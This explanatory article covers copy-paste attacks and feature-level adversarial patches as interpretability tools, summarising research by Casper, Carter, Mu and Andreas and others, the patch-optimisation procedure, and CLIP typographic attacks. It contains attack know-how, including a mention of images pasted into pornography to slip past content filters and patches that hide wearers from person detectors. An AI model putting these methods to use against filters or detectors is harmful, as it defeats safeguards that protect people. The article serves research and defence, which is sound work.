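# Copy-Paste Attacks and Feature-Level Adversarial Patches: What They Reveal About a Model's Learned Associations

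## What is a copy-paste attack, and what is it supposed to show?

A researcher pastes a small photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee and gives the result to an image classifier, a neural network that labels what a picture shows. The classifier correctly labelled the original photograph "bee", but it labels the altered one "fly".

A copy-paste attack inserts one natural image into another so that a classifier gives a wrong answer that fits neither image. In an example from *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* by Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), a traffic light is pasted into a picture of a bee to make the classifier answer "fly". They used the attack to test their own understanding of the classifier. They first ran a computer search for an artificial image fragment that made the classifier mistake bees for flies. They then described what the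 fragment seemed to show and looked for a real object that matched the description. If the real object causes the same mistake, the description has probably captured something about how the classifier works, perhaps an association that its designers would not want. Casper and colleagues also mention that people have pasted small images into pornographic pictures to get them past content filters.

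### Confidences, loss and gradients

A classifier receives a picture as a long list of numbers, three for each pixel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, comes to about 150,000 numbers. The network's layers combine them using millions of adjustable weights and end with one score per class. A final operation, the softmax, turns the scores $z_i$ into confidences $p_i$ that are positive and add up to one:

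$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "bee", "fly" and "ant" become confidences of 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest confidence.

Training usually measures how wrong an answer is with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a bee and 2.41 if it shows an ant. The training program computes the gradient of this loss, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

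The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the input, which is how much the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Anyone with a copy of the network can therefore keep the weights fixed and adjust the picture until the network gives the answer they want. Most attacks on image classifiers work this way.

### Adversarial examples, and why they look like noise

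The term "adversarial example" goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. It means an input that someone has altered, slightly and on purpose, so that a network gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would move a picture to a wrong label of their choosing, and showed a set of photographs that a classifier labelled "ostrich" after changes a person could hardly see. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step:

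$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its true class, $L$ the loss and $\epsilon$ a very small number. Each pixel value moves up or down by $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007, roughly the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the answer of a leading classifier of the time. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known example, in which the classifier labels an altered picture of a panda "gibbon".

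That formula doesn't let the attacker choose which mistake the model makes. A targeted attack aims at one specific wrong class, and its one-step version subtracts the gradient of the loss for that class. The picture's true class is called the source class, and the wrong class the attacker wants is called the target class.

Such small changes are enough because there are so many of them. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 150,000 inputs, changes too small to see add up to a large change in the total. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like this model for the same reasoning to apply.

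This arithmetic also explains why the perturbation looks like noise. Each pixel follows the sign of its own gradient, and nothing in the formula requires neighbouring pixels to form an edge or an object. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a very simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The worst possible perturbation raised the error to 99%. For this model, that perturbation is just the signs of its weights, so it shows nearly everything the model responds to, yet a person looking at it sees nothing related to 3s and 7s.

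In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that the noise does contain recognisable features. They took 200 photographs from 20 classes, computed perturbations with 270 different networks and averaged 2,700 of them for each photograph. The averages showed outlines, such as a shark's, and people choosing among the 20 labels named the object correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A separate classifier, used in place of human judges, did no better than chance on perturbations from a single network. People mostly recognised the original object with its light and dark parts reversed, because these attacks work by cancelling the evidence for the true class. In targeted attacks, Menn and colleagues more often saw imitations of the target class. Neither result helps much in finding out what odd things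 one particular network mistakes for a fly.

### Patches

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues dropped the requirement that an attack be invisible. An adversarial patch is a localised image fragment optimised to change a classifier's output when inserted into a picture. The attacker may alter only a small area, but may change it in any way. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was much less effective than the optimised patches. They argued that the attack works because ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train these classifiers, gives one label to pictures that often contain several things. A network must therefore learn to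 detect the most salient one, and a patch can be more salient than any real object.

The sticker worked because they had optimised it over many pictures, positions, sizes and rotations at once. An attack is universal if it works on any picture. The term came into use with *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), in which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found single faint patterns that changed the answers of six networks on 78% to 94% of pictures not used to make the patterns. A class-universal attack works on any picture of one source class, such as any bee. Casper and colleagues designed their copy-paste attacks to be class-universal because the hypothesis they wanted to test had the form "a bee plus a traffic light gives a fly", which is a narrower claim than "traffic lights look like flies".

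Patches like those Brown and colleagues made are easy to see but hard to describe. Casper and colleagues note that the patches consist of fine, busy patterns without coherent objects, so there is no real object to look for.

### Generators

Casper and colleagues addressed this by searching only among realistic images, using a generator. A generator is a network that turns numbers into pictures, roughly the reverse of a classifier. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained one against a second network, the discriminator, which receives real and generated pictures and outputs the probability that a given picture is real. They compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, each forcing the other to improve. The trained generator passes a list of random numbers through a series of layers, the last of which outputs pixels. The internal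 activations, here called the latent, determine the image. Changing the latent can alter a colour, a texture or a whole shape, while changing one pixel only leaves a speck.

A feature-level adversarial patch is an adversarial patch found by changing a generator's internal activations instead of individual pixels. Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, which can generate pictures of any chosen ImageNet class and was introduced by Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. They also used BigGAN's discriminator to gauge whether a patch looked realistic. The loss that guides the search combines success against the classifier with terms that favour readable patches.

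### ImageNet and shortcuts

ImageNet has been the main testing ground for this research. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its competition version as photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each with one of 1,000 labels. Teams trained on about 1.2 million of these photographs. Between 2010 and 2017, the winners' top-5 error, the share of pictures whose label was missing from the program's five best guesses, fell from 28.2% to 2.25%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained human's error at about 5%. Many classes are similar, such as Indian and African elephants. Ready-made classifiers and generators for the ImageNet classes save an attacker a lot of work.

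In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the contest's validation pictures and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. A third of the pictures showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Accuracy on these pictures is still the figure that vision researchers report most often. The recheck did not cover the training pictures, but if they are at all similar, a network that must attach one label to a cluttered scene has many chances to treat the clutter as evidence.

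Evidence of that sort is called a shortcut, or spurious association, meaning a feature that the model uses to identify a class although it is not part of what defines the class. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass and then fail on a cow at the beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* why ordinary testing misses this. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set contains the same coincidences, so a network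 that relies on location can score as well on it as one that recognizes shape.

### The argument in four steps

Copy-paste attacks are meant to find a model's shortcuts without researchers first having to guess which coincidental association to test.

1. A synthetic patch makes the classifier give the chosen wrong answer.
2. A person can say in words what the patch shows.
3. A natural image that fits the words causes the same mistake.
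4. Therefore the classifier has learned to treat the thing described as evidence for the wrong class.

Each step can fail. First, many patches do not work. Casper and colleagues report that the more requirements a patch had to meet (working on any picture, surviving distortion and not resembling the target class), the less often it succeeded and the more screening they had to do. A patch that survives heavy screening may be a rare accident, and its success alone is weak evidence of how the classifier treats ordinary pictures.

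A person's description of a patch may be wrong even when the patch is effective. Casper and colleagues worry about hidden motifs, patterns that affect the classifier but that people don't notice or name. One of their patches was meant to produce the answer "pufferfish" but clearly looked like a crane (the bird). The classifier also labelled it a crane when given the patch as a full image. But the patch had some of a pufferfish's colouring and pattern, and they suspected that these mattered more when the patch was a small square in a larger scene. If so, someone who wrote down "crane" and pasted cranes into photographs would be testing the wrong idea. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a person who already knows the target class can see traces of it much more easily.

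Pasting in a natural image tests the description of a patch. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) argue in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* that without such a test, nobody can tell whether a patch works because of what people see in it. A failure is informative, but it could mean either that the description was wrong or that the real object was just a weaker version of the right thing. Success is harder to interpret, because a photograph of a traffic light also includes a dark casing, some sky and a hard rectangular border, any of which might be responsible. A researcher who tries enough photographs will also find some that work, whatever the description was.

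Even if all of that goes well, the conclusion about learning does not quite follow. The pasted image might work by covering part of the bee, or the network might find bees and flies so similar that any disturbance changes its answer. A more fundamental doubt comes from work on superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have separate room for, so the features overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that this overlap, though harmless on ordinary pictures, is at least one cause of adversarial examples. The evidence is strongest in toy models, where changing the amount of overlap changes how easily attacks succeed. Nobody has yet had a way to run that test in real models. If traffic lights and flies merely share space inside the network, training still produced a real mistake, but the training photographs need not contain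 any connection between the two.

Some learned associations can be found without an attack. The 2022 paper on automated attacks distinguishes mistakes that come from biases in the data from mistakes that come from the network's particular internal representations. Its example of a data bias is that young children make the classifier call a tandem bicycle a tricycle, which a person looking through photographs of tricycles might well have predicted. It is harder to foresee that black and white birds would push the answer towards "killer whale". Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia-detection network that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, in part by a metal token on the scan. The problem was discovered because the network performed worse on scans from new hospitals. Looking through the data, however, only suggests associations that a network might have learned.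 Any large collection of photographs is full of coincidences, and according to *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) it remains unclear which of them a network picks up in training.

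## How were copy-paste attacks first found, by reading a network's internal features?

Researchers found the first copy-paste attacks while studying what the parts of an image classifier respond to. They looked inside the network for something odd, guessed what mistake it might cause, and pasted one picture into another to test the guess.

Each layer of a classifier contains many units called neurons. For each region of the image, a neuron computes one number, called its activation, and passes it to the next layer. The number can't be interpreted by itself, so a researcher has to find out what makes it large and which classes become more likely when it is large.

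### Comparing two similar classes

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, studied InceptionV1, a network that won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest. They ran a million training photographs through it and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each, which gave a million lists of numbers. A program arranged the lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together, and averaged the lists within each cell of a grid. They then optimised an image to produce each set of averaged activations. The resulting map of small synthetic images is called an activation atlas. One area shows fur and noses, another water, and another text.

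They also estimated how much each cell supports each class. If $h$ is the list of activations and $s_c$ is the score of class $c$ before the softmax, the estimate, called the attribution, is

$$a_c = h \cdot \nabla_h s_c$$

This method multiplies each neuron's activation by how much the class score rises per unit of activation, then adds up the results. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 3 and each extra unit adds 0.2 to the "scuba diver" score, the neuron contributes 0.6.

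To see how the network tells two similar classes apart, the researchers subtracted one class's attributions from the other's. For "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the scuba side included something round, shiny and metallic, which on its own supported "steam locomotive". They concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise divers' air tanks, and adding a similar object to a snorkelling photograph shifted the network's answer towards "scuba diver". For "grey whale" and "great white shark", one detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball beside a grey whale changed the answer to "great white shark", while a large one changed it to "baseball". Noodles appeared on the "wok" side of a comparison with "frying pan", and adding them to pictures of frying pans shifted the answer towards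 "wok", though less strongly.

Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches for each example on 1,000 training photographs of the source class. The network classified about two in five as the target class, or one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They also pasted in squares of random noise to check that the attacks did not work merely by covering the original object. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, a short account by two of the researchers, gives a success rate of 45% for noodles and up to 93% for some other patches.

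Noodles and baseballs work for different reasons. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training photographs simply showed more noodles in woks than in frying pans, which someone looking through them could have noticed. Sharks aren't photographed with baseballs, but the network used one detector for two things that look alike, which people would hardly have guessed from the photographs. According to OpenAI, attacks on such shared detectors were often more effective.

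Many cells of the atlas led to pastes that had no effect, and Carter and colleagues found no attack for some pairs of classes. They tested only one network, and they acknowledged that optimised adversarial patches work far more reliably.

### A formula for each neuron

An atlas still leaves a person to judge what each small image shows. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated that step, and they called the resulting attacks "copy-paste" adversarial examples. Their network, a ResNet-18, names scenes such as "corridor" or "swimming hole". They used pictures in which people had marked which pixels show water, a house, the colour blue and so on, with 1,105 such concepts in all. For each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, they marked the pixels where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and measured how well this area $M$ matched the area $C$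 of a concept:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|}$$

Mu and Andreas used a program to describe each neuron with a formula of up to ten concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. The program kept the ten best formulas at each step, based on how closely each formula matched the neuron's activity, with 1 for a perfect match. An older method that allowed only one concept had labelled one neuron "bullring". The longer formula showed that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Longer formulas raised the average match from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still a loose fit. When Mu and Andreas checked 128 neurons by hand, 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

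Only one set of weights lies between this layer and the class scores, so they could look up which classes each neuron supports. To build an attack, they picked a class, read the formulas of the neurons with the largest weights towards it, and looked for a concept that did not belong. One neuron that supported "clean room" also detected ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". Another neuron supported "swimming hole" and responded to water that was not blue. Colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto".

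Mu and Andreas then showed the altered pictures to three other networks trained on the same photographs. The blue water produced "grotto" in many of the networks, which they took as a sign of a bias in the training data. The igloo did not fool the others in the same way, so they considered it a quirk of the first network. This test is useful but not conclusive, because all four networks are convolutional and could share a weakness for that reason. If the pasted image was too small, the original answer stayed. The igloo otherwise worked quite reliably, while an attack that made the network label a street "fire escape" was more fragile.

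The same procedure worked on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron was active when the second sentence contained "nobody", and its weights favoured "contradiction". In one example, the first sentence described three women preparing a meal in a kitchen, and the model correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows from it. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the right answer became "neither", but the model answered "contradiction". Adding "near a couch" to a sentence about women sitting around a table caused the same mistake. Earlier researchers had already found, by counting words, that "nobody" was among those most strongly tied to contradictions, so this association could have been found without looking inside the network.

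Mu and Andreas warned against treating their formulas as causal proof that a network encodes a concept. A formula describes when a neuron is active, and several neurons together may encode something that no formula captures.

### Describing neurons in sentences

A formula can use only the concepts that someone has marked in the pictures. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed this restriction with a program called MILAN that writes a phrase for each neuron. They showed people the 15 image regions that activated a neuron most and asked what the regions had in common. They did this for about 20,000 neurons, with three people describing each. From these answers they trained a model that chooses the description $d$ of a set of regions $E$ with the highest value of

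$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term favours descriptions that people would give for these regions, and the second penalises phrases they would use for almost any neuron.

To look for weak points, they picked out neurons whose descriptions contained very dissimilar words. One such neuron responded to both animals and vehicles. They chose three pictures containing neither and pasted in objects cut from other photographs. When they pasted in a military vehicle, the classifier labelled the picture "amphibian", which they called completely unrelated to the pasted object. They had misread the label. ImageNet's "amphibian" class means amphibious vehicles, and frogs and salamanders have their own labels, so the network's mistake was fairly sensible. Even without the misreading, one neuron and three pictures would have been thin evidence.

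### A readable stand-in for a closed network

All of these methods need access to the network's internals, which a buyer of a commercial system may not have. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) avoided this by studying a second, more readable network they had trained on the same photographs. The task was to say whether a street scene contained a car, and the closed network, a ResNet-50, was right 97.5% of the time. The readable network, a BagNet, scores each small square of the picture separately and averages the scores, so anyone can see which squares count as evidence for "car".

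Rosenzweig and colleagues collected squares that the BagNet scored in the top 1% for "car" although the pixel labels showed no car there. Some showed trash cans or a curb. They copied each square to 198 positions in its own picture and gave the results to the closed network. The share of car-free pictures labelled "car" rose from 10% to 20% for the closed network and from 37% to 65% for the BagNet. Random car-free squares also caused errors, at about 12 of the 198 positions on average. The BagNet's squares caused errors at many more positions, but at only about 5 when their pixels were shuffled, so sharp edges alone do not explain the result.

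This method's results are less readable because it returns whatever squares the BagNet relies on, and people cannot always tell what those show. Rosenzweig and colleagues noticed that many of the squares contained edges. The closed network was most easily fooled when the square was low in the picture, where cars usually are.

### Written words and CLIP

An attacker can fool some models with handwriting alone. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions, turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers that it can compare. To classify a picture, a user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and takes the caption whose numbers are closest to the picture's. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept both as an object and as writing. One was active for piggy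 banks and for the characters "$$$", and activating it could make the model label a dog "piggy bank". In what is called a typographic attack, a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple made the model answer "iPod". The technology news site The Decoder reported that the word "pizza" likewise made the model label a dog "pizza".

Typographic attacks, such as putting a note that reads "iPod" on an apple, stretch the definition of a copy-paste attack, because "iPod" is a reasonable answer if the question is what the note says. CLIP may well detect both the apple and the note, but it has to choose a single label. The mistake is also easy to foresee, since a model that learns from captions will often see the same words in a picture and in its caption.

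Hernandez and colleagues reproduced the problem in a setting where they knew its cause. They trained a classifier on ten classes, with the correct class name printed in the corner of half the training pictures. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test pictures with random class names, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading text. Using MILAN, they identified 300 neurons that responded to text, and deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

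### Generating pictures from CLIP's neurons

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, used descriptions of neurons to generate attacks automatically. They traced how each neuron affects CLIP's output through the later layers and found that the effect is close to a single direction in the space that images and texts share. They could approximate this direction as a sum of the representations of a few words. Many neurons combined unrelated words. For example, one neuron stood for both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

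To attack a pair of classes, they subtracted one class's text direction from the other's and picked the 100 neurons that mattered most to the difference. They scored each word $j$ by

$$w_j = \sum_n \gamma_{j,n} \, \langle v, r_n \rangle$$

where $v$ is the difference between the classes, $r_n$ is the direction of neuron $n$, and $\gamma_{j,n}$ is the weight of the word in that neuron's description. A language model wrote scenes that combined the true class with the highest-scoring words, and an image generator drew them. The researchers removed pictures that showed the wrong class or lacked the right one. The table gives the number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP when it had to choose between the two classes, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the best of three simpler ways of choosing the words, including one that used random neurons.

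| True class → wrong answer | Words from neurons | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 6.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 |

Most pictures still failed to fool CLIP, but the gap between the columns is good evidence that the neurons contain information about CLIP's mistakes that the words' meanings do not. For birds and frogs, the gap is small compared with the variation between runs. These are not strictly copy-paste attacks because the generator draws the whole scene, so the background or drawing style could also contribute.

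### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as a longer list of features $f(x)$, most of them zero, in the hope that each will stand for one thing. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \, S(f(x))$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$ from the features and $S$ grows as more of them are active. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis, to be tested by changing it inside the network and watching the output.

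Researchers have used such features mostly to defend against typographic attacks. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) added printed words to ordinary pictures, identified the features that respond to the words, and suppressed them. This raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on 171 photographs of everyday objects with misleading sticky notes, but by only 4 and 6 points on two other test sets. On the photographs, an earlier defence, Defense-Prefix, reached 83%, and the two together reached 88%. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses a sparse transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder, to find and suppress the parts of CLIP that respond to writing. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) aims for a defence that needs no training. In all this work the researchers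 already knew the mistake and looked for its cause, whereas Carter and colleagues found the mistake by looking at the features.

### From a class to a particular mistake

Most of these methods find a feature that supports some class. An attacker who wants to turn bees into flies needs something more specific. Suppose that a pasted image changes the source class's score by $\Delta_s$ and the target class's score by $\Delta_t$. The target overtakes the source only if

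$$\Delta_t - \Delta_s > s_s - s_t$$

where $s_s$ and $s_t$ are the scores before pasting. The target must also beat every other class, including the pasted object's own, which is where the large baseball failed. A neuron's weight towards "clean room" is one contribution to $\Delta_t$, and it gives no hint of how far ahead "corridor" was.

Mu and Andreas, like Hernandez and colleagues, mostly started from a neuron and took whichever class its weights favoured. Carter and colleagues and Gandelsman and colleagues compared two classes. This came closer to searching for something that works on a particular set of pictures, but both groups averaged over many pictures. In these early studies, people chose the pasted objects by hand, except for the squares that Rosenzweig and colleagues extracted. Casper and colleagues later reproduced all the known successful examples automatically. Their earlier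 work on feature-level patches had already made the source class part of the search.

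## How is a feature-level adversarial patch made?

Casper and colleagues make a patch by running a BigGAN generator and shifting its latent a little at a time until the images it generates make the classifier report the target class. The source class depends only on the pictures on which the patch has to work. If they all show bees, the patch only has to turn bees into flies, but if they show many kinds of things, it has to be universal.

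The program keeps the weights of both networks fixed and changes only $\delta$, a set of numbers that it adds to the activations in one of the generator's layers.

### One step of the search

1. The program picks a source picture $x$, a transformation $t$ (such as a slight blur or rotation) and a location $l$ in the picture, all at random.
2. The generator, with $\delta$ added to its latent, outputs a patch.
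3. The program applies the transformation and inserts the patch at the chosen location.
4. The classifier processes the altered picture, and the program computes a loss, which falls as the classifier's confidence in the target class rises.
5. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$ and moves $\delta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

It then draws a new picture, transformation and location and repeats the process. Written as a formula, the search looks for

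$$\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(C(x'),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big)+R(x')\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad x'=A(x,\delta,t,l)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of the source picture, the transformation and the location. $A$ stands for steps 2 and 3, which produce the altered picture $x'$. $C$ is the classifier, $y_{\text{targ}}$ is the target class, and $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss for that class. $R$ is the regularisation loss, which contains the terms that favour readable patches.

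The average matters because the attacker doesn't choose which background or transformation is drawn. A patch that works only on one background, or only when its pixels line up exactly, does badly on most draws. For square patches, the transformations were random changes in colour, blur, noise, rotation and perspective.

The generator makes its difference in the fifth step. If $p = G(\delta)$ is the patch that the generator outputs, the chain rule gives

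$$\nabla_\delta L = J_G(\delta)^{\top}\,\nabla_p L$$

where $J_G$ is a table of how much each pixel of the patch changes when each number in $\delta$ changes. An attack on pixels would use $\nabla_p L$ directly, whereas here each number in $\delta$ moves many pixels together.

### The disguise terms

The regularisation loss always includes the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, write it as

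$$TV(a)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(a_{i+1,j}-a_{i,j})^2+(a_{i,j+1}-a_{i,j})^2}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of a picture $a$. A clear sky scores close to zero and a fine checkerboard scores high, so this term discourages busy, noisy patterns.

Smoothness does not stop a patch aimed at "fly" from simply showing a fly, which would teach a researcher very little. Casper and colleagues therefore added three optional terms that make a patch look like something else. They were thinking of animal mimicry. The mimic octopus copies the stripes of a banded sea snake but not its shape, and a ResNet50, a common convolutional classifier, labelled a photograph of one as a sea snake. With the extra terms, the regularisation loss is

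$$R(x')=\lambda_1\,TV(x')+\lambda_2\,F(q)+\lambda_3\,H(q)-\lambda_4\,\mathrm{CE}\big(C'(q),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big)$$

Here $q$ is the patch, cut out of the altered picture $x'$ and resized, and the $\lambda$s set the weight of each term.

The second term, $F$, comes from BigGAN's discriminator and is large when the discriminator classifies the patch as fake. In the usual form of this loss, a discriminator score of $s$ gives a loss of $\log(1+e^{-s})$, so a score of 2 (probably real) gives 0.13 and a score of −2 (probably fake) gives 2.13.

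The third term uses a second classifier, $C'$, and the entropy $H$ of its answer, which measures how undecided it is:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

The entropy is zero if $C'$ puts all its confidence in one class, and 6.9 if it spreads its confidence evenly over 1,000 classes. Lowering it pushes the patch towards looking clearly like one particular thing. The target class would often be the easiest thing to look like, so the fourth term subtracts the cross-entropy loss for that class. The total then falls as $C'$ becomes less confident that the patch shows the target. On its own, this term would allow a patch that looks like nothing at all. It also has no lower limit, so too large a $\lambda_4$ could make it outweigh the attack objective.

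None of the terms specifies the disguise, so the search settles on a crane or anything else that works. For $C'$, Casper and colleagues used two ResNet50s that had undergone adversarial training, meaning that their training images included adversarial examples. They found that patches made with these networks were easier to interpret than those made with ordinary classifiers. This is probably because faint noise can make an ordinary classifier label an image "crane" when a person sees no crane.

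The researchers intended the disguise more to show people what sort of realistic feature might cause a mistake than to fool them. The disguise often partly fails, as with the crane that kept a pufferfish's colouring. For the bee and the traffic light, they left out the three terms and used the simpler loss.

### Patches, regions and channels

Casper and colleagues tried four ways of changing an image, and the square patch was generally the most successful. It covers a sixteenth of the image (56 by 56 pixels out of 224 by 224) and can go into any photograph.

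A region attack changes an image while the generator is still producing it. The output of a generator layer, called a latent, is a grid of positions with a list of activations, called channels, at each one. The attack replaces all the channels in one square of the grid, an eighth of the latent, with learned values. The remaining layers then turn the result into an image, so the new feature can blend into its surroundings. The drawbacks are that the source image must come from the generator and the square stays in one place throughout the search.

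A generalised patch starts as a region attack. The program compares the picture before and after the change, smooths the differences and keeps the 10% of pixels that changed most. It cuts out this area, which can be any shape, and can then paste it into other pictures. For both region attacks and generalised patches, an extra penalty keeps the altered picture close to the original, by a measure designed to match human perception.

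Channel attacks change a quarter of the channels at every position, which alters textures across the whole picture. Casper and colleagues could easily make a channel attack for a single picture but found it difficult to make one that worked on any picture, so they settled for class-universal attacks and showed the best five of 16.

### Printed patches and unseen networks

To test patches on physical objects, Casper and colleagues generated 100 disguised universal patches and printed the ten that produced the highest average confidence in the target class. They photographed each one beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. Without a patch, the classifier labelled all nine objects correctly. Over the 90 photographs with patches, its average confidence in the target class was 0.312, more than half of what the same patches produced when inserted digitally. Shrunken photographs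 of the target class, pasted in digitally, had reached only 0.0024.

The standard deviation was 0.318, compared with 0.289 for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the results ranged widely, from photographs that worked very well to photographs that hardly worked. The 90 results are not independent, because each patch appears in nine of them. The ten patches were also the best of a hundred, so the test shows that a good patch can survive printing but does not measure the success rate of an average one.

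In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the network's weights. Casper and colleagues simulated this by optimising patches against seven networks at once and then testing them on a separate ResNet50. Many patches failed. A sizeable fraction gave an average target confidence above 0.1, and the published examples are the best five of 64. Two of the seven networks were the adversarially trained ResNet50s, which share the test network's architecture. Still, a patch that fools the test network cannot depend only on peculiarities of the seven networks used to optimise it.

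They also tested a defence by training the ResNet50 on 1,024 pictures, half of them attacked, for five pairs of similar classes, such as lion and tiger. Its accuracy on the two-class task rose by 60 percentage points for patch attacks, 32 for region attacks and 33 for channel attacks. Choosing between two classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000, and the network might still be vulnerable to other attacks.

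### From pixel patches to generated flowers

The averaging over pictures, transformations and locations comes from Brown and colleagues, the inventors of the toaster sticker. They built on an earlier method that averaged over transformations, and added the average over pictures. Their search maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(y_{\text{targ}}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

which is the first part of the later formula with the sign reversed, and with the patch's pixels $p$ in place of $\delta$. Brown and colleagues also tried a disguise. They made the patch stay close to a picture chosen in advance, a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, and it kept much of its strength. When they tried a printed patch on a commercial phone app, it had some effect, but only if it filled a large part of the picture.

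Some other researchers trained a generator to output faint perturbations, while others searched the latent space of an already trained generator. Casper and colleagues point out that the latent-space searches had used small datasets, such as handwritten digits, house numbers or celebrity faces, and were not intended to interpret the classifier.

Hu and colleagues searched the latent space of the image generator BigGAN for pictures of dogs which, on a T-shirt, would stop a program from detecting the wearer. BigGAN was trained on random inputs clustered around zero, and inputs far from zero tend to produce unrealistic pictures, so Hu and colleagues limited each input number to a range around zero. A wider range allows stronger attacks but gives less realistic dogs. They scaled the scores so that each detector had 100 points without a patch. One detector's score fell to 8.7 with a dog patch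 made for it, compared with 64.7 for a plain grey patch and 3.3 for a garish patch optimised pixel by pixel. With the same dog patch, a detector of a different design scored 60.0, slightly below the 61.5 it scored with the grey patch.

A latent also contains far fewer numbers than a picture. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) searched over only 128, about a thousandth as many as a search over pixels would involve. With so few numbers, it could do without gradients, trying variations and keeping the ones that worked.

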